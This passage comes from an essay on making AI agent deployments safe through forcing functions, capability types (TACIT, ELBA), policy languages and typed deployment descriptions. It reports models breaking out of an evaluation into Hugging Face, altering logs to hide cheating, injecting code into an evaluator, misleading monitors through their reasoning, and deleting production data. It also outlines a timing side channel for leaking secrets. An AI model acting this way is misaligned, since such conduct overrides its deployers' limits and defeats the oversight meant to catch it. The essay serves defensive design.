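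Grout and Downs connect the GM wire with what Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, called a forcing function in 1988. A forcing function blocks the next step until the user has completed the one before it. Norman described three kinds:

- An interlock makes steps happen in the right order. A microwave oven runs only with its door closed, and stops if someone opens it. The analogous device for an agent would pause it whenever its monitor stopped responding.
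- A lock-in keeps an operation going until it is safe to end, as when a word processor asks about unsaved work before it closes. By analogy, a framework could keep an agent's sandbox and log in existence until the monitor had received the last record, so that ending the session couldn't erase the evidence.
- A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place. A gate on the basement stairs, for example, stops people who are fleeing a fire from running past the ground-floor exit. The analogy for agents is to keep production keys off any machine where an agent does test work. The PocketOS agent found its key on just such a machine.

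Toyota extends the idea to whole production lines. Under jidoka, machines stop themselves when something goes wrong, and workers pull the andon cord when they notice a problem first. Stopping a line is expensive, but Baudin's commenter calls the cost an investment because each stop gives people a reason to find the cause. Grout and Downs are more guarded, pointing out that the willingness to correct a cause comes from managers and workers, whichever method a factory uses.

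Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments resembles a line stop, since its teams spent the month on repairs. Pausing one agent is far less disruptive. However, if hundreds of agents depend on one monitor, an interlock will halt all of them when the monitor crashes, and someone will soon ask for a way to override the interlock.

### Design out the hazard, then guard it, then warn

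The dish and the wire protect the product. To protect people, machine designers follow ISO 12100, an international standard. Keyence's *3-step Method*, a guide from a company that sells industrial sensors, gives its order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk through the machine's own features.
2. Safeguarding, such as guards and interlocks.
3. Information for use, such as warnings and instructions.

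In an older edition, ISO (2003) explained that measures built into the machine are likely to remain effective, but even well-designed safeguarding "may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. The current edition dates from 2010, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft replacement that was open for comment until September 14.

By analogy, inherently safe design for an AI agent means withholding production credentials when the job doesn't need them. Safeguarding means adding a monitor or an approval step, and information means noting in the manual that the sandbox covers only shell commands.

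This order shows a limit of the rule that an agent with production credentials must have a monitor. A format with no way to leave out the monitor eliminates one mistake by the deployer, but the agent still holds the credentials, and the monitor can still miss something. The monitor is a guard worth requiring, but it doesn't remove the hazard.

### Two EU laws

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes the same three steps a legal duty for manufacturers. It requires that guards "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". This requirement is modest but realistic, as surveys of defeated machine guards confirm.

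More specific provisions require that removing a fixed guard take tools and that, where possible, the guard be unable to stay in place without its fastenings, so that an unfastened guard doesn't look secure. If a component of an interlocked guard is missing or fails, the machine must not start, or must stop, which is called failing closed. Where a wrong connection could cause a risk, the design must make that connection impossible. If it can't, the manufacturer must mark the parts to show how they connect.

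The regulation also covers machines that have to run with a guard removed for certain operations. Selecting the mode for these operations must simultaneously disable every other mode, allow hazardous functions only while the operator keeps acting on a control, restrict those functions to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from triggering them through the machine's sensors. A manufacturer who cannot meet all four conditions must provide other protection for the person doing the work.

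An agent framework built on the same principle might let a deployer turn off the monitor only in a mode that also removes production credentials and internet access and ends when the deployer walks away. Claude Code's `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter usually requires approval, but the command then runs without a sandbox.

For machines with self-evolving behavior, the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". Manufacturers must also prevent operators and the machine itself from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard. That requirement would address the concern about agents that rewrite their own permissions, but the regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves. A coding agent is outside that definition, though an agent that controls a robot arm may not be. The regulation replaces the current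 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

The EU's AI Act puts safety measures in a similar order for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment, education and migration. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the Act requires eliminating or reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then controlling the risks that remain, and then informing deployers and, where appropriate, training them. Because the design step allows reducing risks as well as eliminating them, a launcher that refuses unsafe settings could probably satisfy it, as could a format that cannot express them.

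Article 9 does not apply yet. In July, the EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. For machinery, the EU will instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

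### Weak evidence on defects

Shingo's stated goal was zero defects, but accounts of poka-yoke rarely include the defect counts that would show how close a factory came. Grout and Downs give no defect rate for the switches or the weld nuts, before or after mistake-proofing. Hamilton, who worked at the manufacturer United Electric Controls, recalls that Shingo's methods had "substantially bolstered" its performance. But he credits poka-yoke together with a method for changing over machines faster, so the separate benefit of each is unknown.

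Baudin's commenter recalls visiting a Japanese line that assembled inlet manifolds, a part of an engine. The hosts let the visitors work on the line and challenged them to produce a defective assembly, and nobody could. Unlike ordinary workers, the visitors were trying to cause an error. Still, this is one person's recollection, and the visitors presumably did not tamper with the line's sensors.

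Even a perfect record can be weak evidence that a device works if the record is short. When a factory finds no defects in n items, the 95% upper limit on the true defect rate is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 good switches are compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. If workers had been leaving a spring out of one switch in every 2,000 before the dish was introduced, they would have had a 22% chance of making 3,000 in a row correctly without it. Factories are also likely to install a device after a bad spell, when defects might have fallen anyway, and they may retrain their workers at the same time.

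Grout and Downs find Shingo's checks on output less effective than conventional statistical control when the defect comes from variation in a measurement, such as a shaft that is slightly too thick. In AI deployment, a simple check can catch a missing monitor, just as it can catch a missing spring. But if a monitor's catch rate falls from nine attacks in ten to seven, the defect is more like the shaft's, and only repeated measurement would reveal it.

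### Where the analogy breaks down

A factory step can go wrong in only a few ways. Baudin's commenter says the designer of a device should ask whether each action or item could be missing, misplaced or malformed, which makes about 30 questions for a job with ten steps. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a shell. A command of 40 printable characters can take about 10⁷⁹ forms, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the rest are still too many to list.

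The deployer's choices are much closer to those in a factory. Twelve on-off settings give 4,096 combinations, few enough for a program to check them all, and the same settings recur from one deployment to the next. Mistake-proofing therefore carries over better to the deployment description than to what the agent does once deployed.

Feedback on AI deployments is also slower. A worker using the dish notices a missing spring within moments, whereas a deployer can run an unmonitored agent for months without visible harm. Shingo's method depends on people noticing errors and improving the process, but many unsafe deployments would show no sign of error.

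Factories also have the advantage of being able to check physical parts directly. The machine detects a nut by whether current flows through it, while a launcher's only evidence that a monitor exists may be a file that names one. Text can also mislead a check in a way that a missing nut can't. Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled the monitors that relied on it, and an attacker can write text specifically to mislead them. The people in the two settings differ less, since a GM operator under pressure could have defeated the check by wedging a spare nut against the wire. But that operator still needed the machine to weld the panel, while a programmer who dislikes the launcher can start the agent without it.

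## Proofs: what types and restricted languages can rule out

A proof can cover every program an agent might write, even though nobody could list them all. Since the 1970s, programming language researchers have designed compilers that accept only some programs, and have proved that every accepted program has a certain property. In 2026, groups in Lausanne and San Diego applied this method to AI agents that write their actions as small programs. A compiler checks each program before any of it runs. How much this guarantees depends on what the compiler checks and on which parts of the system are trusted without proof.

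### Soundness

A type is a label on a value or a piece of code that determines how the rest of the program may use it. The compiler checks these labels before it translates the program into a form the computer can run. It rejects `3 + true`, for example, because addition needs two numbers and `true` is a truth value.

Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved that well-typed programs in a small language cannot "go wrong", meaning that they never misuse a value in this way. He showed that the checking algorithm accepts only programs that satisfy the typing rules, and that any program that satisfies them runs without type errors. If A is the set of programs the compiler accepts and E is the set of programs free of type errors, then A ⊆ E. This property, called soundness, has the same form as W ⊆ S, the requirement that every configuration a deployer can write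 be safe.

If the compiler accepts a program, the program has no type errors, no matter who wrote it or how long it is, so nobody has to read it to check for them. This matters for agents, which write code faster than people can review it.

A sound type checker rejects some good programs. Milner describes a function that applies another function to both members of a pair. Using it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words would be harmless, but the typing rules reject this because the lists have different types. Milner wasn't sure how burdensome such restrictions were. By then, programmers had used the checker for nearly two years in ML, an ancestor of OCaml, and it had caught a significant proportion of their errors.

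Milner's theorem doesn't rule out programs that delete a database, since deletion needn't involve a type error. To rule them out, types have to record what a program can do to the outside world as well as what kind of data it handles.

### TACIT: secrets that only pure functions can touch

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe TACIT, a system built on the programming language Scala. Instead of calling tools one at a time, the agent submits a short Scala program:

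1. The compiler checks the program in a restricted "safe mode".
2. If the check fails, nothing runs. The agent receives the error messages and can try again.
3. If the check succeeds, the program runs. It can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.
4. The agent receives the output, with any secret data blanked out.

The researchers assume that the model may be cooperating fully with an attacker. They trust the compiler, the library, the software that runs the checked code and, optionally, a second language model that runs locally.

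The check is based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value that gives its holder permission to use a resource. For example, a program can write to a file only if it holds the value `f` that represents that file. Scala's types record which capabilities a value holds, so a function that takes some text and writes it to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces list the capabilities the function can use, and `Unit` means it returns no useful result. A function of type `String -> String`, with no braces, holds no capabilities and is called pure. It can compute a result, but it can't write, send or change anything.

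Secret data reaches the agent's program inside a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent lacks the capability needed to take it out. What the agent can do is call the wrapper's `map` method, which applies a function to the data inside and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions. If `secret` holds the contents of a key file, the compiler accepts this line:

`secret.map(_.trim.toUpperCase)`

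Trimming spaces and capitalising letters is pure computation, and the result stays wrapped. If the agent prints it, the agent receives `Classified(****)`, while the real text goes only to the user's terminal. In the researchers' tests, one agent's program included this instead:

`githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }`

The compiler rejected it because printing uses a capability and `map` requires a function that uses none. Code that writes the key to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason. Every operation in TACIT's library that could leak the key needs a capability, so the requirement on `map` blocks all of them, in any combination, without a list of forbidden ways to leak a key.

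An ordinary sandbox can't stop a leak that combines two permitted actions. Odersky and colleagues consider an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to send text to a model in the cloud. The leak happens when data moves from the first action to the second, without crossing the sandbox's boundary. TACIT tracks the data instead. The agent can still work with secrets. For example, it could summarise confidential contracts without reading them, by passing the wrapped text to the trusted local model and getting back a wrapped summary.

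File permissions in TACIT are also temporary. To use a folder, the agent calls `requestFileSystem` and supplies a block of code. The library passes the block a capability, `fs`, which is valid only until the block ends. An agent might try to keep its access by having the block return a small function for later use:

`() => fs.access("secret.txt").read()`

The type of this function has to list `fs`, but `fs` has no meaning outside the block, so the block's result cannot have that type and the compiler rejects the program. One agent in the tests got this error when it tried to return a list of file handles, which may have been an innocent mistake.

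The compiler does not check which folder a path belongs to, so code inside the block can ask for a file outside the permitted folder. TACIT's library refuses such a request with an error while the program is running.

Rejecting a program before it starts avoids the partial changes that stopping it halfway can leave behind. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives the example of an account with a balance of 100. The model's code subtracts 50 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. If the system had found the mistake only on reaching the faulty line, the code would already have subtracted 50, and a retry might have subtracted another 50.

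LACUNA also lets a developer set permissions by where the program calls the model, instead of with a permission list. The program calls the model where it needs a result, and the model's code can use only what is available at that point. With capability tracking switched on, a call placed where no network capability is available cannot produce code that uses the network.

### ELBA: a citation the agent cannot invent

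*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a similar system called ELBA. ELBA uses Haskell, a language where every function's type shows whether the function has side effects. The paper's main example is an agent that searches for papers and writes a bibliography. The developer wants every entry to come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, because language models sometimes invent references.

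A developer could give the agent a general code interpreter, but then the agent could make up an entry and save it with Haskell's ordinary `writeFile` function. Another option is a single tool that fetches an entry and saves it in one step. This prevents invented entries, but the agent can no longer sort or filter entries with code, so the model has to read through them one by one. ELBA lets the agent write code freely around three library functions:

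| Function | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `dblpSearch` | A search request | Identifiers of matching papers |
| `dblpFetchBib` | One identifier | A `Trusted Bib`, the full entry from DBLP |
| `appendToBibFile` | A `Trusted Bib` | Adds the entry to the file |

The library hides the constructor for `Trusted` (the function that builds values of that type), so code outside the library can't call it. The agent can therefore get a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching one from DBLP. It can still write an invented entry as text, but a program that passes that text to `appendToBibFile` fails the type check because text is not a `Trusted Bib`.

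The remaining function, `writeFile`, has a type marked `IO`, which stands for unrestricted input and output. The developer requires the agent's program to have the type `BibIO`, which allows only the effects of the three library functions. A call to `writeFile` anywhere in the program is then a type error.

The guarantee covers only where an entry came from. The agent could still cite an irrelevant paper or add the same one twice, and DBLP itself could be wrong.

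A control protocol could use the same technique. If only the monitor's review function can build a `Reviewed Command`, and the function for running commands accepts no other input, no valid program can run an unreviewed command.

### Why sub-agents inherit the limits

In ELBA, the model writes a complete program each time it is called. If the agent needs to see a search result before deciding what to do, its program fetches the result and calls the model again with the result in the new prompt. This second call starts a sub-agent. Because the call is inside a `BibIO` program, Haskell infers that the sub-agent's program must also have the type `BibIO`.

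A parent agent can impose a stricter type on a sub-agent, such as one that allows no effects. It can't impose a looser one, because requesting an `IO` program would be a type error, just as calling `writeFile` is. The sub-agent has no separate settings file in which somebody could forget a restriction.

This helps with the problem, raised by Franco and Gershenson, that agents can be safe individually but unsafe together. ELBA type-checks the parent, its sub-agents and the developer's code as one program. Two agents that a deployer starts separately and connects through a message channel would still need some other check.

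Zhou and colleagues prove that ELBA's approach works for any suitable language, which they call L. They define a trace as the sequence of tool calls with visible effects that a program makes in one run, and write traces(*e*) for the set of traces that program *e* can produce. A type *t* guarantees a property P if, for every program *e* in L,

*e* has type *t* ⟹ P(traces(*e*)).

The theorem states that any such guarantee still holds after agent calls are added to L, provided that the system type-checks every program the model writes before running it.

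The proof turns a program with agent calls into an ordinary program with the same traces. It treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns program text and gives each agent call a depth *n*, which limits how many levels of sub-agents it can start.

- At depth 0, a call returns nothing.
- At depth *n* + 1, the proof replaces the call with an ordinary function in L. This function asks the model for a program and type-checks it, then either runs it or returns nothing.
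- The model's program may contain further calls, but only to depth *n* or less, and the proof has already replaced those.

By induction, replacing the calls never changes the traces. The result is a well-typed program in L, so P holds for it. P also holds for the original program because the traces are the same.

The proof holds regardless of the model's intentions or capabilities, but it adds no protection beyond what the language and library already guarantee. If a developer exported the constructor for `Trusted` by mistake, the theorem would still be true, but the agent could invent citations.

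### Where ELBA relies on refusal

ELBA's file permissions combine the two approaches. An agent can open a file only with a value of type `Path`, which it gets by starting from a permitted folder, `root`, and adding a file name. The line `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` fails the type check because it supplies text instead of a `Path`. But the compiler accepts `root // "../other"`, where `..` means "go up one folder", because any text may follow the `//`. ELBA works out the real location while the program runs, and stops with an error if that location is outside the permitted folder.

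The information-flow example relies on run-time errors even more. An information-flow label is a tag on data that records who may see it or which sources influenced it. ELBA handles these labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label for everything the program has read. Suppose a program downloads a page from an untrusted site and then tries to write it to a destination that only accepts data from trusted sources. The program passes the type check, but LIO updates the label after the download and throws an error when the program tries to write.

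A program can therefore express the unsafe step, but LIO blocks it at run time. Researchers have published soundness proofs for LIO, so run-time checks can be backed by proof too. Unlike a type error, however, a run-time error can come after the program has already acted. ELBA requests a new program from the model after a type error, when nothing has run yet, but doesn't retry after a run-time error.

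Labels also tend to restrict an agent more and more as it works. Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that in a basic design, one untrusted result marks the agent's entire conversation as untrusted and limits which tools it can call afterwards. Their system, FIDES, stores a result in a variable if adding it to the conversation would make the label more restrictive. The model can then refer to the result without reading it.

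In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) add agents to a small formal language with information-flow labels and prove noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs never changes what an unauthorised observer can see.

### Proving a plan safe before acting

Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* proposes that an agent write out its whole plan, and prove it safe, before reading any data. For a request to summarise someone's email, the plan would be to fetch the messages, summarise them and return the summary. A prompt injection in one of the messages can't add a step, because the plan was written before the agent read them.

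Malicious instructions could still get into the plan through the user's request or a tool's description, so a checker compares the plan with a policy before the plan runs. In Meijer's example, the policy forbids any flow of data from fetched email into the body of a message to an outside address. Checking a proof is much easier than writing one, so the person running the agent doesn't need to trust the model that wrote it.

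The hard part is specifying what counts as safe. Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent plans to delete `*.txt`, every text file in the folder. This plan passes if the specification requires only that the two named files be gone afterwards. Meijer adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, but in the article's example it appears only in the deletion tool's specification, where it protects files that don't match the pattern. The bad plan would still pass because it deletes both named files. To catch it, the plan's own specification must also require that every other file survive.

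Types require less detail than precise specifications. Odersky and colleagues chose them partly because such specifications are often unavailable or impractical, but a type like TACIT's can't express "delete these two files and no others". TACIT and ELBA also let an agent read data and then decide what to do next. A plan written in advance is harder for an attacker to influence, but the agent can't adapt when it finds something unexpected. Meijer accepts that some checks will have to wait until run time in any case. Java, for example, checks a program's types before it runs, but can only check whether a position in a list exists while the program is running.

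### Why restricting a language helps

In a sufficiently general permission system, no tool can always determine whether any agent could ever obtain the production key.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table if certain rights are already in it. For example, if Sam creates a file called Data, Sam becomes its owner and can then give Joe the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it before.

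The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and starting table, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. The paper shows how to build a permission system that imitates any given machine:

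- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has to itself. So is the machine's current state, which is held by the subject where the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine is a command that deletes some rights and enters others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

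The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. So no algorithm can decide every question about leaks, because it could then also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that this leaves room for proofs about particular systems, and that designers would have to work with restricted cases. They showed that if every command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm can always decide whether a right leaks. They admitted that this restriction is unrealistic, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. If commands cannot create anything, the question is also decidable, but answering it may take impractically long. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year, in which the time needed to decide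 grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Agent frameworks resemble the general model when agents can create sub-agents and pass permissions to them. This is a reason to limit delegation to a few simple patterns, even if none of the excluded patterns is dangerous in itself. With fewer patterns, a tool may be able to work out where a permission could end up.

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing access policies (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). Each policy permits or forbids an action by someone on something, under stated conditions. Cedar has no general loops and no side effects. It denies any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. These limits allow an exact translation of the policies into logical formulas that an automatic solver can always decide. In the paper's tests, translating and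 solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

An example is a to-do list application. One policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer replaces the two with a single policy that looks equivalent. The solver compares the old and new versions over all possible requests and finds that an intern called Aaron can no longer see his own lists. A deployer could use the same method to check whether any request exists in which an unmonitored agent gets a production key.

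Cedar's answers hold for a fixed set of policies. An agent that could add itself to the administrators' group would gain their access without any change to the policies, so the deployer also has to control who can edit the groups. Cedar works by refusing requests that the policies don't allow, and Odersky and colleagues note that Amazon already uses it this way to restrict agents' tools. They argue that such policies offer little more than access lists, and can't require part of a program to be free of side effects, whereas TACIT requires this of code that handles secret data.

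Cedar can also fail open. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if a policy causes an error during a decision, Cedar ignores that policy. This is harmless for a policy that permits something, because the default is to deny. But suppose a policy forbids access when the request's `monitor` field is "none", and a request arrives with no such field. Cedar would ignore the policy because of the error, and another policy could then permit the unmonitored agent's request. Cedar's optional validator, a type checker for policies, is designed to catch this mistake by requiring a policy to test whether an optional field is present before using it.

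### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only watch a program and stop it cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies the rules it can enforce. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, these are safety properties, which require that something bad never happen. The actions so far must be enough to tell whether the program has broken the rule.

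"Never send a message outside the company after reading a customer record" is a safety property. The monitor records whether the agent has read a customer record and, if it has, stops the agent before it sends a message outside the company. "Every session eventually delivers its log" is not a safety property, because at any moment the log might still arrive. A deployer can get most of the benefit by adding a deadline and stopping any agent whose log is an hour late, although the monitor can't make the log arrive or keep the deadline from passing.

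A runtime monitor also can't enforce noninterference exactly, because the property compares runs. If an agent sends the message "Meeting at three", a monitor that observes only that run can't determine whether a different secret would have changed the message. Systems such as LIO instead enforce a stricter rule that data from a secret source may not go out at all, which also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing. A type checker examines the program instead of a single run, so it can rule out leaks on every path the program might take. The theorem about ELBA also covers properties that compare runs, because it concerns the set of all traces a program can produce.

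Schneider's limit also applies to a language model that reviews another agent's commands, if it can only let them through or stop the agent. A monitor that can also change commands or insert its own can enforce somewhat more. In both cases, the limit is for a monitor that always recognises a violation, which no language model does.

### What the proofs assume and leave out

A proof about a language doesn't protect anyone if a compiler bug lets an unsafe program through. TACIT relies on Scala's capability tracking, which is still experimental, and on a library of about 1,000 lines that people have to get right. Computer-checked proofs show that the underlying type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode delivers what it promises. TACIT's full guarantee is therefore well supported but not yet proved.

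Proofs on paper can also contain mistakes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One was in an argument about systems whose commands each make only one change.

**Unsafe language features.** Scala lets programmers override a value's type, and Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` hides side effects inside code that appears to be pure. TACIT excludes such features with an import line that selects safe mode, and Haskell has a compiler flag for the same purpose. A launcher that omitted the line or the flag would still run agents, but without the guarantee. Library authors can also mark their own code as safe, and the compiler accepts the label without checking it.

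**External commands.** When a TACIT program starts another program, Scala's types no longer apply, and the only protection left is a list of permitted commands. The researchers recommend listing only specific safe commands, but an example in TACIT's documentation permits `python`, which can run any code the agent writes. For security-critical deployments, the researchers also recommend an ordinary sandbox.

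**Timing.** A pure function can't send a secret anywhere, but it can take longer for some secrets than for others. An agent could write a function that runs slowly if the first bit of a key is 1, and measure the delay. Each call reveals one bit, so a key of 40 characters, each with 64 possible values, would take 240 calls. TACIT isn't designed to prevent this.

TACIT wraps a file's contents only if somebody has designated its folder as classified. If a password is in a settings file outside those folders, the agent receives it as plain text, and no type rule applies.

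**Wrong but permitted actions.** The agent that deleted PocketOS's production data used a valid token. If a typed library had offered a function for deleting a volume, a program that called it on the wrong volume would have passed the type check. A library can leave that function out or limit it to test volumes, but only if someone foresees the problem.

An existing agent such as Claude Code can use TACIT without modification, but the compiler checks only the code that the agent submits to TACIT. If the deployer leaves the agent's ordinary shell tool on, the agent can use it to open the key file. The guarantee therefore depends on a setting in the deployment description, which the compiler does not check.

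## Design analysis: a deployment description with no unsafe combinations

TACIT's compiler doesn't check deployment settings, but they can have types too. Working through a few settings shows which unsafe combinations a stricter deployment description can exclude and which depend on facts outside the description.

### From 54 combinations to 14

This example is an illustration, and real deployments have many more settings. A deployer makes four choices:

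| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Network | none, listed (only sites on an allow-list), open |
| Monitor | none, afterwards, live |
| Safeguards | on, reduced |
| Credentials | none, test, production |

Safeguards are protections that a developer normally ships with a model, such as filters that block requests for malware. Anthropic reduces these safeguards for organisations that measure how well a model can hack, because the filters would distort the result.

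With a separate field for each setting, a deployer can write 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. Suppose the organisation has four rules:

1. Every agent has a monitor.
2. An agent with reduced safeguards has no network, a live monitor and no production credentials.
3. An agent with production credentials has a live monitor and no open network.
4. An agent with an open network has a live monitor.

Rule 1 removes 18 combinations. Of the remaining 36, rule 2 removes 16, rule 3 removes 4 more, and rule 4 removes 2, which leaves 14.

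Reduced safeguards get the strictest rule because safeguards can make a large difference. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily they attack the systems around them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get.

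A checker could apply the four rules to every description. The alternative is to replace the four fields with three kinds of deployment:

```
Deployment =
    CapabilityTest  { credentials: none or test }
  | ProductionAgent { network: none or listed }
  | OrdinaryAgent   { credentials: none or test, access: Access }

Access =
    Limited { network: none or listed, monitor: afterwards or live }
  | Open
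```

The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the braces hold the fields that the deployer fills in. A capability test always has no network, a live monitor and reduced safeguards, so it has no fields for them. A production agent always has production credentials, a live monitor and full safeguards. An ordinary agent has full safeguards, and if its access is `Open`, its monitor is live.

The new description allows 2 + 2 + 2 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 14 distinct arrangements, all of which obey the four rules. Only 14 arrangements obey the rules, so the description can express every permitted arrangement and no others. In set notation, W = S, provided S is defined as the set of arrangements the four rules permit.

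Most deployment descriptions are text files, though, so a deployer can still type `network: open` under a capability test. The launcher has to convert the text into one of the three alternatives, and the one for capability tests has no field for that setting. The launcher should then stop with an error, because if it ignored the line, the deployer would believe that the test had internet access. This is still a refusal, but it happens only once, when the launcher reads the file, and no later code can receive the forbidden combination.

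Programmers know this technique from Alexis King's *Parse, don't validate*. A validator checks the data and passes it on unchanged, while a parser makes the same check but returns the data in a form that can hold only valid values. King's main example is a list that must not be empty. The type `NonEmpty` stores one element separately from the rest of the list, so the list always has at least one element.

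The `listed` value should hold a list of this type. A deployer who wants no network access then has to choose `none`, and nobody can write the empty allow-list that different products interpret in opposite ways. The format should also leave out wildcards, because an allow-list whose only entry matches every site gives the same access as an open network.

### Making the monitor a required part

A description can list a monitor as `live` when none is running. Before July, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations in which its models broke out. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or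 an evaluation.

People can forget a written requirement, but they can't forget an input that the launcher needs in order to run:

`start(deployment, monitor: LiveMonitor)`

Only one function can create a `LiveMonitor`, and it does so only after the monitor responds to a message. A better check would be to send the monitor a planted example of bad behavior and require it to raise a flag, because a program can respond to messages and never flag anything. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions plans for automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The monitor also has to keep signaling after the agent starts, so that an interlock can pause the agent if the monitor crashes.

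**Logs.** The framework should record each action itself and give the agent no capability to write to the record. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated, for example by injecting code into the evaluator's container. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. But even a log the agent can't alter contains text the agent wrote, which can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's reasoning would have done.

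**Rewards.** Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Another Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, adds that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that a separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI also accidentally let some of its graders, language models that score another model's attempts, read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a detector for it and scanned earlier training runs.

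A detector finds the mistake after training has started. A type can prevent it:

```
Transcript { task, reasoning, actions, answer }
Graded     { task, actions, answer }

reward : Graded -> Number
```

A reward function of this type can't use the reasoning, because its input has no reasoning field. A single function converts a `Transcript` into a `Graded` value, so programmers have to get the conversion right once rather than in every environment. This works only if the software keeps reasoning separate from the start. If a transcript is one long piece of text, its type doesn't show which sentences are reasoning.

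The monitor does need the full `Transcript`, so training can penalise the reasoning even though the reward function never receives it. This happens if the monitor ends a run because of something in the reasoning and runs that end early earn no reward. Anthropic seems to have had a similar concern, since it modified the classifier that monitors its training environments to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

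Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on unreliable reasoning, and rewarding the final answer can change the reasoning that leads to it. Removing a field from the reward function does not address either of these problems.

### Rules for who checks whom

Some settings of a control protocol defeat its purpose, such as letting a model review its own work or giving the reviewer a budget of zero checks. The deployment description can exclude these settings, but each exclusion leaves a related problem that the description can't detect.

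| Requirement | How the description enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is not the author | One table gives each model a single role | The same model appears under two names |
| The reviewer checks something | The budget is one check plus a number of extra checks | One check for every million actions |
| Somebody receives the flags | The recipient is a required field with no default | The recipient doesn't understand the flag |
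| Silence stops the agent | There is no setting for what happens on a timeout | Somebody approves without looking |

The table of roles adapts an example from Wayne's newsletter post *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable*, in which a program keeps separate lists of a person's friends and enemies and must ensure that nobody is on both. Wayne replaces the lists with a single table that maps each person to "friend" or "enemy". Each person can appear in the table only once, so nobody can be both. The table of roles likewise gives each model only one role, but the description must separately require that at least one model is a reviewer.

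OpenAI's experience shows why a recipient isn't enough. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board and a route into the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

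OpenAI has since reversed the default. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. In a typed protocol, a flagged run could continue only with a value such as `FalseAlarm`, which a named person creates by signing a finding, so the run could not continue if nobody responded. The on-call staff in June could still have signed one, but they would have had to state that the alert was false, which is a stronger claim than saying the run could continue.

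### Facts that no type can know

The type of a value can show that a deployer asked for a sealed sandbox, but not whether the sandbox is sealed. In Anthropic's supposedly offline exercises, a description with `network: none` would have been valid even though the sandbox had network access.

The obvious remedy is to test the sandbox first:

```
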